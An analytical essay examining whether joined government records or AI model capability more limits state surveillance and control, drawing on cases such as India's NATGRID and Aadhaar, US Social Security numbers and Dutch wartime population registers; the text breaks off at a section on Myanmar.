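# Administrative data integration and AI-enabled concentration of state power

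## Government records and the question of what limits state control

Administrative data are the records that public bodies create while taxing, licensing, policing, insuring or paying people. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's glossary entry *administrative data* defines them as a byproduct of running public programmes. Each office kept what its own work required, and none set out to describe a whole person. *What is administrative data?*, a guide from ADR UK, a programme that opens such records to researchers, gives British examples including exam results, hospital visits, tax records and the electoral register. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Data at the U.S. Census Bureau* adds the addresses that the Postal Service holds to deliver mail.

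A modern government has a great deal of information about each resident, but it is spread across offices that often cannot read one another's files. Writing on artificial intelligence (AI) and authoritarian rule mostly overlooks this. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) observe in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that such writing concentrates on what the systems can do or on the harm that follows. Ordinary records, once joined, may give a state much of what it needs to watch and control people, and joining them may be the hard part.

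### One resident in six filing systems

Ruth Keller, an invented resident of an American city, has a nine-year-old son. The tax agency has her employer's name, her wages and a record of the donation she deducted, which went to a civil liberties group. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for her inhaler and for a therapist she sees at a clinic on Thursday afternoons. The motor vehicle office has her photograph, number plate and address. Her son's school keeps his attendance record and a list of adults who may collect him. Her application for SNAP, the federal food benefit, lists a household of two. The voter roll shows her address and which elections she voted in, but not how she voted.

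None of the six offices has a reason to write to her. But the vehicle office also has a second car at Keller's address in the name of Daniel Marsh, who is on the school's list. An official who sees both facts next to the SNAP form will suspect a partner with undeclared wages. The clinic's bills and the number plate suggest where her car will be on Thursday at four. An official could also guess her politics from the gift and the voting history. The file also lists things she would miss if somebody took them away, including the food benefit and the driving licence.

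Marsh may be her brother, who parks there and fetches the boy on Thursdays, and nothing in the six files would settle the matter. Linking records can give a more complete picture of someone's life that is still wrong. ADR UK's *Getting started with administrative data* lists the "more complete picture of people's lives" that researchers can get by linking such records as an advantage, but it also notes that the records are often messy and have gaps.

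The worry about Keller's gift has real counterparts. In *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance* (2025), Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that political appointees could use tax records of donations to civil rights organisations or gun-rights groups to discredit opponents. Venzke also cites a precedent from half a century ago, when President Nixon used tax data and personnel records against political enemies without a joined database. A government with a short list of targets needs only a cooperative official in one office. Joining records matters more when the list is long or when the government doesn't yet know whom to target.

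### Pooled, linked and searched records

Data integration means making records held by different bodies usable together, and governments do this in three ways. The crudest is to copy all the records into one database. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) describes press reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body of the second Trump administration, wanted to build such a database from US federal agencies' records.

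A government can instead link particular files for a particular purpose. Venzke quotes a US commission that proposed a national service to join data "on an individual project basis only". Staff would keep each project's linked file separate, remove identifiers, and delete the data and close the link when the project ended. An analyst could use such a file to learn whether food benefits improve school attendance, but not to look up Ruth Keller.

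The remaining design, used by India's National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID), leaves every record where it is and adds a system to search them. While the grid was still a plan, the Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that the grid would link the databases of "provider agencies", such as telephone companies, to the intelligence and investigative agencies that wanted to use them. Ghosh (2026) reported in *Police, Investigating Agencies Can Be Allowed To Access GST Data Via NATGRID* that in October 2026 the council that runs India's goods and services tax was likely to consider a proposal to let police request tax records over the same grid.

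For the officer at the screen, a search system may be no different from a pooled database, though it sounds more modest because it doesn't create one giant database. Suppose the officer enters Keller's identity number. The system forwards the number to the tax, health, vehicle, school, benefit and voter databases, each returns her record, and the screen shows all six together. A pooled database stores these combined records in advance for everybody, while a search system assembles them on request. The officer reads the same page either way, and the searched version may be more current because it comes from the live records rather than last month's copy.

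The designs differ when a search starts from a trait instead of a name, such as a request for every SNAP household with a second car at the address. A pooled database can answer that immediately, while a system that accepts only names and numbers would require an officer with unlimited queries to look up every number in the country and save the results, in effect rebuilding the pooled database. Keeping records with separate agencies also lets each agency control access to its own. The tax office, for example, can log each query, cap the number of queries or cut the connection.

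The usefulness of that switch depends on who uses it and when. Hindustan Times' *Private firms made 17 million queries on vehicle databases between 2024-2026* (2026) reports that India's National Informatics Centre had issued 25,314 sets of login credentials to private entities, which made 17 million queries before the central government cut their access. The article also cites a security company's discovery of a service on the messaging app Telegram that sold vehicle records for five rupees a lookup. The vehicle registry's contents got out without anyone needing to move the registry itself.

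NATGRID seems to have run on a smaller scale. Vision IAS's *Govt links intel grid to national population register* (2025), a second-hand source written for civil service candidates, reports about 45,000 requests a month on a grid now connected to a population register of some 1.19 billion residents. If each request concerns one person, that is one lookup a year for roughly every 2,200 people on the register, which looks much more like pursuing suspects than watching a population. However, Organiser's *NATGRID* (2026), an admiring account in a partisan Indian weekly, describes a newer tool that searches all the sources from a single point and proposes connections no investigator had asked about. With that tool, investigators can start to answer questions that would otherwise require a pooled database.

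The reach of NATGRID, India's intelligence grid, still depends on which databases are connected to it. In 2021 India's law minister told parliament that the Election Commission had not shared its voter roll with the grid, as Deccan Herald's *EC has not shared any electoral roll data with NATGRID* reports. A file compiled on someone through the grid at that time would therefore have lacked the commission's voter roll data.

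Most integration serves more ordinary purposes than these, and many people would be worse off without it. When the benefit office can confirm Keller's wages with the tax agency, she does not have to send in her payslips, and her son's school can enrol him for free meals without asking her to prove her low income again. A state that pays benefits through separate programmes will also sometimes pay the same person twice, and comparing the lists is the obvious way to find out. Venzke, who opposes wholesale consolidation, grants that sharing data can make programmes work better, and Brookings calls reducing fraud and waste a worthy goal.

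Matching records sometimes uncovers little fraud. Brookings cites a new check on certain telephone claims at the US Social Security Administration, which flagged two claims in 110,000 as probably fraudulent while retirement claims took 25 per cent longer to process. This was one tool applied to one type of claim, and the result may show only that few people commit this kind of fraud, so it is weak evidence about record matching in general.

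### Legibility and infrastructural power

The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for the state's ability to identify and measure the people, land and property it governs without relying on a local guide. His essay in the web magazine Cato Unbound (*About this Issue*) begins with a Connecticut road that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. These names work for neighbours but would confuse an ambulance dispatcher, so the state calls it Route 77. Fixed surnames made people identifiable in the same way. When Florence tried to list its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside, where officials rarely went. Scott writes that the ignorance of premodern officials was "directly proportional to the fragmentation of their sources of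 information". He was writing about bushels and parish names, but the argument that separate databases limit state control is similar. Scott did not think legibility was wicked in itself. His 1998 book *Seeing Like a State* notes that good records helped the authorities in the German-occupied Netherlands to find and deport Jews, and that the same capacity could in principle have been used to feed them.

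The other idea comes from the sociologist Michael Mann. In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can shout for anyone's head and get it if the person is at hand. Rulers of ancient empires had this power but little infrastructural power, so a subject out of their sight was fairly safe. Modern democracies reverse the combination. Their leaders need the consent of voters, courts and organised interests, but their tax offices can reach nearly everybody. In 1984, Mann already counted the ability to store and instantly recall masses of information about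 citizens among the state's powers. Joining administrative data adds to infrastructural power, but whether it also adds to despotic power is a separate question.

### Surveillance without concentration, and the reverse

Concentration of state power means a shift of control to a few officials whom courts, legislatures, voters and other agencies can no longer check. Either it or surveillance can exist without the other. Mann distinguishes infrastructural power, a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions, from despotic power, its rulers' ability to act without negotiating with groups in society. He calls a state with high infrastructural and low despotic power "bureaucratic", and the capitalist democracies come close to this type. "Imperial" states, such as Rome, have the reverse. Only the "authoritarian" type is high on both, and Mann's examples, Nazi Germany and the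 Soviet Union, probably gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power. A government might hold a complete file on a citizen who can still read it, correct an entry, sue the benefit office and vote the minister out, while a junta with a few paper lists may answer to nobody.

Integrating government records can weaken the limits on state power. While records are held separately, an official who wants a person's tax return must ask the tax office, which may refuse. That possibility of refusal is a small, informal check on power, and a shared system can remove it without a new law. Sania and colleagues make a related point about centralised AI systems, where fewer institutions can veto or constrain the use. Joined records also let senior officials monitor those below them. In *Information capacity and social order*, Chen and Greitens (2022) found that platforms in Chinese local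 government made officials more accountable within the bureaucracy and also made it easier to demobilise protest. Such accountability is welcome when the superiors are themselves answerable to someone. Mann expected greater infrastructural power to make despotic treatment of individuals and marginal groups more likely, even in democracies, while leaving dominant groups about as strong as before.

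### The claim and its rivals

The claim under study is that limited data integration constrains a state's control over its population more than limited model capability does. Model capability means how well an AI system reads, recognises, predicts or acts, apart from the data it is given. If the claim is right, integration is what economists call the binding constraint, the input whose increase would currently add most to the outcome. The binding constraint can change over time and can differ between outcomes. For example, a state that can already look up any named person may still be unable to pick out future protesters from a crowd.

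Chen and Greitens provide some of the best support for the claim. Most research on the subject had concerned how states collect information, but the Chinese officials in their study were buying technology to connect "information islands", records that one bureau held and another could not use. Officials who spend money on joining records presumably find separate records a hindrance, though we cannot infer from this what a better model would have done for them.

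Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems, from licence plate cameras in the United States to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police system in Xinjiang that combines records and sends out names for investigation. They found that widespread data integration and the use of civil records for policing were among the features that enable authoritarian practices, and concluded that such practices do not "depend on highly capable models". IJOP uses advanced computer vision to take in images, but investigators found that fairly simple rules lay behind the detentions. The study cannot show which features matter most, or whether data integration is necessary for authoritarian practices or just common in the systems it covered, because the researchers selected publicly documented systems that used AI for surveillance or policing and left features that work against authoritarian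 outcomes for later study.

They also found that fragmented systems can serve authoritarian ends. Their example is the American network of Flock Safety cameras, which has thousands of separate customers and no single body in charge. This is less of a problem for the claim than it appears, because the fragmentation is in ownership and responsibility. Police can search the data across jurisdictions, and the network has connections to state and national databases. The data is therefore integrated through search, with the added drawback that nobody in particular is accountable for the network.

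A rival view is that state control is limited by what AI models can do. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), a paper from Oxford, argues that AI enables new degrees and forms of social control because it can process unprecedented volumes of data in real time and make decisions without human intervention. On this view, states already had the records but lacked the capacity to read them. Linked records on every resident are of little use to a ministry whose analysts can open only a few thousand a week. A good enough model might also do some of the linking, for example by matching R. Keller on one list to Ruth Keller on another.

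Others doubt that records or models will give rulers what they want. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that the "binding constraint" is prediction error. A system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off, and any change to the cut-off that flags fewer innocent people will also miss more real opponents. They do not expect more data or better engineering to remove this trade-off. They accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, so their argument applies to guessing what Ruth Keller will do next but not to looking her up.

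In the October 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy, Lian argues that autocrats who can see more still depend on people to enforce their orders, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. China has many such people. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), lists neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations among the foundations of the party's control. If staffing is what limits control, a state that links all its records will mostly identify more people to visit than its staff have time for.

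Law is the remaining possible limit, and unlike the others it often works by keeping records apart. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency proposed Total Information Awareness, a programme to search government and commercial databases for patterns of transactions that might precede a terrorist attack. According to Brookings, the government appeared to think some of the sharing would require amending the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts what federal agencies may disclose about individuals, and Congress cut off funding in 2003 after a public outcry. Part of the research continued under a group that worked with the National Security Agency. Where only a statute separates two databases, legal restraint and lack of integration are a single limit, which a government can remove by repealing or ignoring the statute.

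## How to tell which input is the limit

Evidence that a state used joined records does not show that a lack of them had been limiting its control. Data, models, staff and legal permission may all be necessary for control, but the state may already have had enough joined records, just as nearly every police station already has enough electricity. An officer needs electricity to look up Ruth Keller, but a second power line would not help the officer find her any sooner.

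Economists who advise poor countries face the same problem. Roads, schools, courts and banks all help an economy grow, but no government can fix everything at once. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposes looking for the binding constraint. It gives each distortion a multiplier, λ, equal to the welfare gain from easing it slightly, ignoring any effect on the others. The binding constraint is the distortion with the largest λ, which need not be the largest distortion. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing heavily but gain almost nothing from dropping the tax if its firms see nothing worth investing in.

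### Scarce inputs that do not bind

Brazil and El Salvador both grew slowly around 2000. Both saved little, and workers in both had few years of schooling by Latin American standards. Hausmann and colleagues looked at what each country was willing to pay for more savings and more schooling. In October 2001, Brazil had the highest real lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and El Salvador had the lowest. Brazil had borrowed abroad until lenders doubted it could repay, while Salvadoran banks had more money than local borrowers wanted and were lending it in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad began sending home far more money, investment in El Salvador did not rise. Returns to schooling were among the highest in the region in Brazil and below the regional average in El Salvador. The shortage of savings limited growth in Brazil but not in El Salvador.

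Having many separate databases doesn't show that their separation limits a government. Santos and Hani explain in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that skills are a binding constraint only when they are scarcer than the other things firms need alongside them. Similarly, a ministry with forty unlinked databases and six inspectors may well be limited by its lack of inspectors rather than its unlinked data.

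The limiting input can also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues suggest that as the economy grew, weak institutions increasingly held it back and may eventually have become the binding constraint. Similarly, a finding that separate records limited a police force in 2015 could have been correct then but no longer hold.

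### Control as the output of five inputs

Let Y stand for control, meaning the number of people a month whom a state can pick out for a reason of its own choosing and then penalise. This is a narrow definition. It leaves out people who censor themselves because they think somebody might be watching, and Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that authoritarian governments get a good deal of compliance in that way, well beyond what they can actually monitor. The definition does have the advantage that one can count something. Y depends on five inputs:

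- D, access to data: how many of the state's records an official can use together.
- A, accuracy of data: how far those records are true and attached to the right person.
- M, model capability.
- S, staff: the people who check names, knock on doors and can be relied on to do it.
- P, legal permission: the uses that the law, or anyone else with the power to refuse, allows.

Accuracy needs its own symbol because it can fall while access grows. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe local officials who underreport trouble when their leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when the leaders demand vigilance. Joining the officials' files spreads the distortion to more users. Repression can also spoil the data it depends on. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study of AI censorship in China. The study found that the AI censored less accurately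 where there had already been more censorship and repression, because frightened people hide what they think, and that more data did not easily fix the problem.

The simplest way to combine the inputs is in fixed proportions, like flour and eggs in a recipe:

$$Y = \min(D, A, M, S, P)$$

The function min picks the smallest number in the brackets. To be comparable, each input is measured by the control it could support if the other four were unlimited. Suppose a state has enough usable records to act against 2,000 people a month, models that could work through the files of 6,000, and staff to deal with 4,000. Its accuracy and permission would each support 10,000. In thousands, Y = min(2, 10, 6, 4, 10) = 2. Doubling the models would leave Y at 2, but doubling the data would raise it to 4. Data and staff would then both be the limit, so raising Y further would require more of both, until models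 also became a limit at 6.

Few real inputs are as rigid as eggs. A good model might guess from camera footage what a missing record would have told the police, and a large staff can read by hand what a poor model cannot. The constant-elasticity form allows for this:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i w_i\, x_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is input i and w<sub>i</sub> is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. As σ approaches 0, the formula becomes the fixed-proportions one. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1, because a plentiful input then does little to make up for a scarce one, and substitutes when σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula is undefined, and Y is instead the product of the inputs, each raised to the power of its weight.

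Take the same state, drop accuracy and permission to keep the sums short, and give data, models and staff equal weights. With σ at 0.5,

$$Y = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{4}} \approx 3.27$$

| | Fixed proportions | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (data 2, models 6, staff 4) | 2 | 3.27 | 3.82 |
| Double the data | 4 (+100%) | 4.50 (+38%) | 4.62 (+21%) |
| Double the models | 2 (no change) | 3.60 (+10%) | 5.26 (+38%) |
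| Double the staff | 2 (no change) | 3.79 (+16%) | 4.98 (+30%) |

With partial substitution at σ = 0.5, doubling the models helps, but much less than doubling the data. At σ = 2, doubling the models helps more, because it adds six points while doubling the data adds only two, and points are nearly interchangeable. One extra point of data would still be worth more than one extra point of models. The switch comes at σ = 1, where each of the three doublings adds 26 per cent. The claim that data is the limit therefore assumes that usable data is scarce and that models are poor substitutes for it.

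Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) offer some support for the second assumption in *Why does AI hinder democratization?* They find that AI and communications technology have hindered democracy in many countries over the past decade, and argue that rulers gain more than civil society groups because rulers are more likely to have access to administrative data. If they are right, models and data are complements, but this does not show that any particular ruler is short of data rather than models.

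Nobody appears to have estimated σ for state control, and an attempt in another field suggests how hard it would be. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether researchers can replace computing power at four AI companies, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. When they counted the number of large experiments that the computing power could run, for the same companies and years, σ was about zero, which makes the inputs almost perfect complements. "Data" is at least as hard to define. A ministry may seem to have plenty of data if it counts its records, but little if it counts the residents on whom it has a complete file.

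### Inputs that change one another

Both formulas treat the inputs as separate, and they are not. A better model makes integration cheaper, most obviously when a language model matches records that share no identity number. The full effect of a better model on control then has two parts:

$$\frac{dY}{dM} = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial M} + \frac{\partial Y}{\partial D}\cdot\frac{dD}{dM}$$

The first term is what the model adds by reading or predicting better from the records already available, and the second is what it adds by making more records usable. With fixed proportions, if doubling the models from 6 to 12 also raises usable data from 2 to 3, control rises from 2 to 3, entirely through the second term. An observer who saw arrests rise by half after a new model arrived would probably conclude that models had been the limit, but the state could have achieved the same increase with its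 old models by giving everyone a common identifier. Hausmann and colleagues' equation has a similar second term, and they advise reformers to concentrate on direct effects because the indirect ones are so hard to work out. That advice is risky here, since the indirect effect may be most of what a new model contributes. The indirect effect has a ceiling, however, because no model can match a file that the tax office refuses to hand over.

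Models can also change how many staff a government needs. Sania and colleagues note that AI sharply reduces the labour that surveillance takes, which makes models a substitute for staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formalises this substitution for AI research rather than policing. In its model, a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises the work done per unit of computing power by η (eta) per cent and also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ (mu) per cent. The second effect eases a staffing limit without any hiring. But models can also increase the need for staff. If a government requires a person to verify each alert, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, a system that produces more alerts produces a longer backlog.

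AI can also make the existing staff more obedient. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, distinguishes between using it to watch subordinates and using it to replace them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to find and remove officials who delay orders, leak or refuse to cooperate, unless democracies write new legal protections. Either use would raise S, and watching officials might also raise P, since some of them are the people with the power to refuse. Gunitsky doubts that rulers can stop depending on staff altogether, because they would come to rely on a few engineers whose work they cannot judge and who could delay an alert or alter what the ruler sees. A headcount would not show this dependence, because the staffing limit would now be a few people who are very hard to replace.

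### Signs of each limit

Growth economists look for four signs of a binding constraint, which Santos and Hani take from Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner's *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (2008). The input should be expensive, output should move when its supply changes, and people should be trying to get round the shortage. The fourth sign is called "camels and hippos", because activities that need little of the scarce input should be doing better than those that need a lot, as camels do in a desert. A government short of joined data can be expected to put a lot of money or political effort into linking databases, and to rely on methods that work with a single database.

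Applied to the five inputs, these signs give the following tests.

| If the limit is | We should observe | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Simple rules have large effects soon after agencies join their records; agencies buy or copy records they cannot get by asking | Joined records lie unused |
| Accuracy of data | Wrong matches and stale entries waste officials' time; correcting old records helps more than adding new ones | Control grows although the records stay poor |
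| Model capability | Joined records lie unused until a new model arrives, and the same staff then do far more with them | Simple rules do as well as the new model |
| Staff | Names pile up unvisited; better data or models only lengthen the queue | Penalties rise with no new staff |
| Legal permission | A working link stays switched off; control jumps after a change of rules, with no new technology | The rules change and nothing follows |

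The right-hand column addresses a problem the method has had in practice. Mercer-Blackman complains in *Constraints to growth* that the method seldom produces priorities at development banks, because almost any problem turns out to be a major constraint in some context. The same would happen here if no evidence could show that an input is not the limit.

In some cases the limit is fairly easy to identify. China's camera networks were limited by models, since millions of cameras are of little use without a way to monitor the footage, as Liyanage (2024) observes in *Tyranny of City Brain*. The country's Zero Trust system was probably limited by permission. According to Gunitsky, it compared records from more than 150 government databases to find corrupt officials. Chen reported in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that it had helped to catch 8,721 of them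 while confined to 30 counties and cities. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it watched. Since the system had the records and was finding people with them, a shortage of data or models does not explain the retreat. The resistance came from officials rather than from a statute, so P has to cover anyone who can refuse. The number caught does not measure accuracy, which also depends on how many honest officials the system flagged.

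Other signs fit more than one limit. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines a crackdown in which US federal agencies use legally purchased bulk datasets to identify the people behind anonymous protest accounts. Such purchases get around a shortage of usable data, which might come from incompatible computer systems or from a law against asking another agency for the same facts. Only a change in one of the two would show which is the cause.

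### What case studies cannot show

Most of the evidence on state surveillance is case studies, and researchers choose cases for their notoriety. Nobody opens a human rights investigation into a database link that officials never used. Published cases will therefore overrepresent systems that worked, or at least frightened people.

Several inputs also tend to change at once. A government that begins a crackdown may connect its databases, hire police, buy cameras and loosen the law in the same year. If detentions then triple, any one of those changes could be the cause, or all of them may have been necessary. Estimating every input does not necessarily solve this problem. Whitfill and Wu did so and still advise caution, partly because much of the variation in their data comes from the companies scaling up their computing throughout the period.

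The most useful comparisons are those in which only one input changes. For example, a link between agencies might reach some districts a year before others, or a court might cut off one source of data while the police keep their software and staff. Even then, the result holds only for that place and starting point. The same new link can look decisive where data is scarcer than staff and worthless where staff are the limit.

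A single well-documented case can reliably refute a claim that something is a precondition. If police detained thousands of people using simple rules, advanced models were not necessary for those detentions. But the case doesn't show whether a better model would have let the same police detain even more people, so it doesn't establish whether the model was the binding constraint.

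## National identity numbers and population registers

The easiest way for a government to join its records is to use the same identity number for each person in all of them. Suppose the US tax agency and Medicaid want to combine two tables, each with one row per person and a column for the identity number. A program first puts the numbers into the same format, for example by removing hyphens. It then indexes the tax rows by number, looks up each Medicaid number in that index, and merges the matching rows. With ten million people in each table, this takes about twenty million steps, which a laptop can do in minutes. Comparing every name in one table with every name in the other would take a hundred trillion comparisons, and would still leave doubt about which records match when people share a name.

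Linking records by identity number works only if both offices have collected the number, each person has only one, and the number is on the right file. Small error rates add up as more offices are linked. If each of six offices has the correct number for 99 per cent of people, and their mistakes are independent, about 94 per cent of people will have a combined file with no wrong or missing link. The other 6 per cent may have a record missing from their file or someone else's record added to it.

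A common number also becomes more useful as more offices adopt it, which gives the remaining offices more reason to join. If six offices each used their own numbers, linking every pair would require fifteen translation tables. With a common number, each office adds one column to its records, and a seventh office that does the same can link to the other six at once.

### How the Social Security number and Aadhaar spread

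The Social Security Board introduced its number in 1936 to track workers' earnings for their pensions. Roosevelt issued *Executive Order 9397* in 1943 mainly to get federal agencies to use the same number, though it also required them to keep the information they exchanged under the order confidential. Its preamble, which the Social Security Administration reproduces, gives economy as the reason. About seventy million people already had accounts, and a "single, unduplicated" system would save agencies from creating their own.

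Few agencies used the Social Security number until they had computers. The tax agency adopted it in the early 1960s and the armed forces followed later in the decade. By then officials were also discussing a national data centre. In 1967 a witness described to the Senate a single body of data from various agencies that would identify people, probably by Social Security number (quoted in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). Public protest stopped the data centre, but agencies kept the number in their files. In 1974 Congress made it unlawful for agencies to deny someone a benefit for refusing to disclose the number, with exceptions for uses that federal law required or that were already established. Puckett (2009), in *The Story of the Social Security Number*, calls it "a nearly universal identifier". In 2025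 it became one of the identifiers used to check voters' citizenship through SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system.

An identity number can change people's behaviour before any agency uses it to link records. In 1986 Congress required taxpayers to give a Social Security number for each dependent child aged five or over. Taxpayers claimed about seven million fewer dependants on the next year's returns. Some of the missing dependants were real children whose parents had not yet applied for a number, but others were invented or had been claimed by both of their separated parents. Taxpayers stopped making many of these claims because the tax agency could now check them easily.

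India designed its identity number for general use from the start. Aadhaar is a random twelve-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India has issued to more than a billion residents since 2010, after recording their fingerprints, irises and faces. An office or shop can send the authority a person's number and fingerprint, and the authority replies yes or no depending on whether they match. The US Social Security number has no such check, so anyone who learns someone else's number can give it as their own.

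Enrolment in Aadhaar was officially voluntary, but ministries began requiring the number for benefits, and the government later demanded it for tax returns, bank accounts and mobile phones. In 2018 the Supreme Court allowed the requirement for benefits and income tax but struck it down for bank accounts and phones. Parliament restored voluntary use by banks and phone companies a year later. The Home Ministry had meanwhile been compiling its own list of residents, the National Population Register. In a written answer in the Rajya Sabha, *Proposal to scrap Aadhar Card* (2014), a minister said the government was "actively considering" how to bring the two schemes together.

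### Fingerprints at the ration shop

India sells subsidised grain through local shops, and some dealers sell part of it privately. If every buyer must match a fingerprint to an Aadhaar number, a dealer can no longer record a sale to somebody who never came. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied what happened when the eastern state of Jharkhand introduced this check. In the experiment, which covered 132 sub-districts with 15.1 million beneficiaries, shops in 87 randomly chosen sub-districts started using the check, while those in the other 45 continued as before.

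The fingerprint check alone did not measurably reduce leakage, the grain that the government pays for but beneficiaries never get. A fingerprint proves who came to the shop, but the dealer can still hand over less than the full ration, and the government kept sending every shop the same amount as before. The check also cut the value of what households received by about 10 per cent if they had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand.

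Leakage fell only after the state began using the data to reduce deliveries. From 2017, officials used sales records to work out how much grain each shop should have left over, and cut its next delivery by that amount. Dealers who had already sold the surplus had less to hand out, so honest customers lost part of their rations too. The evidence for this stage is weaker because officials did not choose at random where to apply it. The researchers estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries, or between 10 and 13 per cent of those covered, lost access to benefits at some point during the whole reform.

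The number and the fingerprint reader therefore gave the state a reliable log of who had collected food, but the log affected dealers only when officials acted on it. None of this needed a capable model. The loss of rations was not control as the previous section defined it, because nobody had targeted the people who lost them. But millions of people now depended on a database check for their monthly ration, and a government could use that dependence to target someone.

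### NATGRID and the population register

NATGRID, the search system shared by India's police and intelligence agencies, is now in regular use. According to The Week's *NATGRID asks states to use its database to control criminal activities* (2025), it serves 11 central agencies and every state police force, and the office that runs it wrote to state police chiefs in July 2025 asking them to use it more. GKToday's *India's National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID)*, a summary for exam candidates, reports that some state officers find that logging in is slow and results take longer than expected.

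NATGRID is a partial example of the idle joined records that the previous section listed as evidence against the view that access to data is the limit. Its users may be too few or poorly trained, or the portal may be too slow for them to use the joined records in practice. The government does not seem to be rushing to give it more money. Devdiscourse's *Budget for NATGRID slashed by 27 per cent* (2026) gives an allocation of about 1.09 billion rupees for 2026-27, less than one rupee for each resident on the population register. The cut could mean that the expensive construction is over.

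The reported link to the National Population Register dates from December 2025. Vision IAS and SuperKalam, two sites for examination candidates, both describe it, but their accounts derive from one newspaper report in The Hindu. The link may be older, since The Wire's earlier article *MHA-run NATGRID scales up surveillance with real-time 360 profiling of individuals* already named the register among the grid's sources, alongside bank, passport, tax and telephone records. The register would still add what those sources lack, a list of residents by family. An officer who has identified an account holder from a bank record can use the register to find the names of the holder's parents, spouse and children.

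The register's main weakness is that it is out of date. Officials last updated it across most of the country in 2015 and 2016, so it has the wrong address for many people who have moved and omits younger children. SuperKalam notes that the cabinet approved the 2027 census without separate money for updating the register. Better access to the register will therefore help most with identifying relationships, which change slowly, and least with finding where somebody lives now.

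NATGRID's legal authorisation does little to limit it. The government approved it by executive order in 2012. According to a critical article that SuperKalam summarised in January 2026, it has no statute of its own and no independent oversight, while access is spreading to lower police ranks.

### The Dutch register under German occupation

Dutch municipalities had kept continuous population registers since the nineteenth century. By 1940 they had a card for each resident, listing an address and a religion, but the country had no national identity number. In January 1941 the German occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Refusing was dangerous partly because officials could check the religion on the municipal cards. The authorities also introduced an identity card that was unusually hard to forge, and stamped Jews' cards with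 a J.

About 73 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France, according to the historian Marnix Croes in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006). The Dutch registers clearly helped the occupiers to compile deportation lists and find people at home, but the comparison cannot isolate their effect on the death rate, because Belgium and France had lists as well.

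Belgium also had municipal population registers, but they did not record religion, and in 1940 the occupiers ordered a separate register of Jews. In Paris the police kept a card index of Jews by name, street, nationality and occupation. For the round-up of July 1942 they took out about 27,000 cards and arrested about 13,000 people. Many of the others had heard warnings, some from policemen, and left home, so having their addresses was not enough to find them.

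Historians have several other explanations for the Dutch death rate. A civilian administration with strong SS influence ran the Netherlands, while the army governed Belgium and much of France. The Vichy government handed over foreign Jews more readily than French citizens, and its cooperation weakened after 1942. Most Jews in Belgium were recent immigrants with less reason to trust officials, and resistance groups there organised hiding places earlier. More than half of Dutch Jews lived in Amsterdam, where the occupiers could concentrate their staff. Croes also points to large differences in survival between Dutch municipalities. The cards cannot explain those differences, since every municipality kept the same kind. He attributes part of them to how hard the German security police in each district hunted people in hiding.

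The register probably raised the number of deaths, though nobody can say by how much. Persecution on this scale required a record of each person's address and religion and a police force willing to use it, but no common identity number, computer or statistical model.

### Myanmar's checkpoints

Myanmar's army had no comparable register when it seized power in 2021. Its records were on paper, scattered across township offices and full of mistakes. An editorial in Frontier Myanmar, an independent magazine, described the lack of accurate population data as one of the few respites for activists, who could avoid household checks, use another identity or bribe a soldier.

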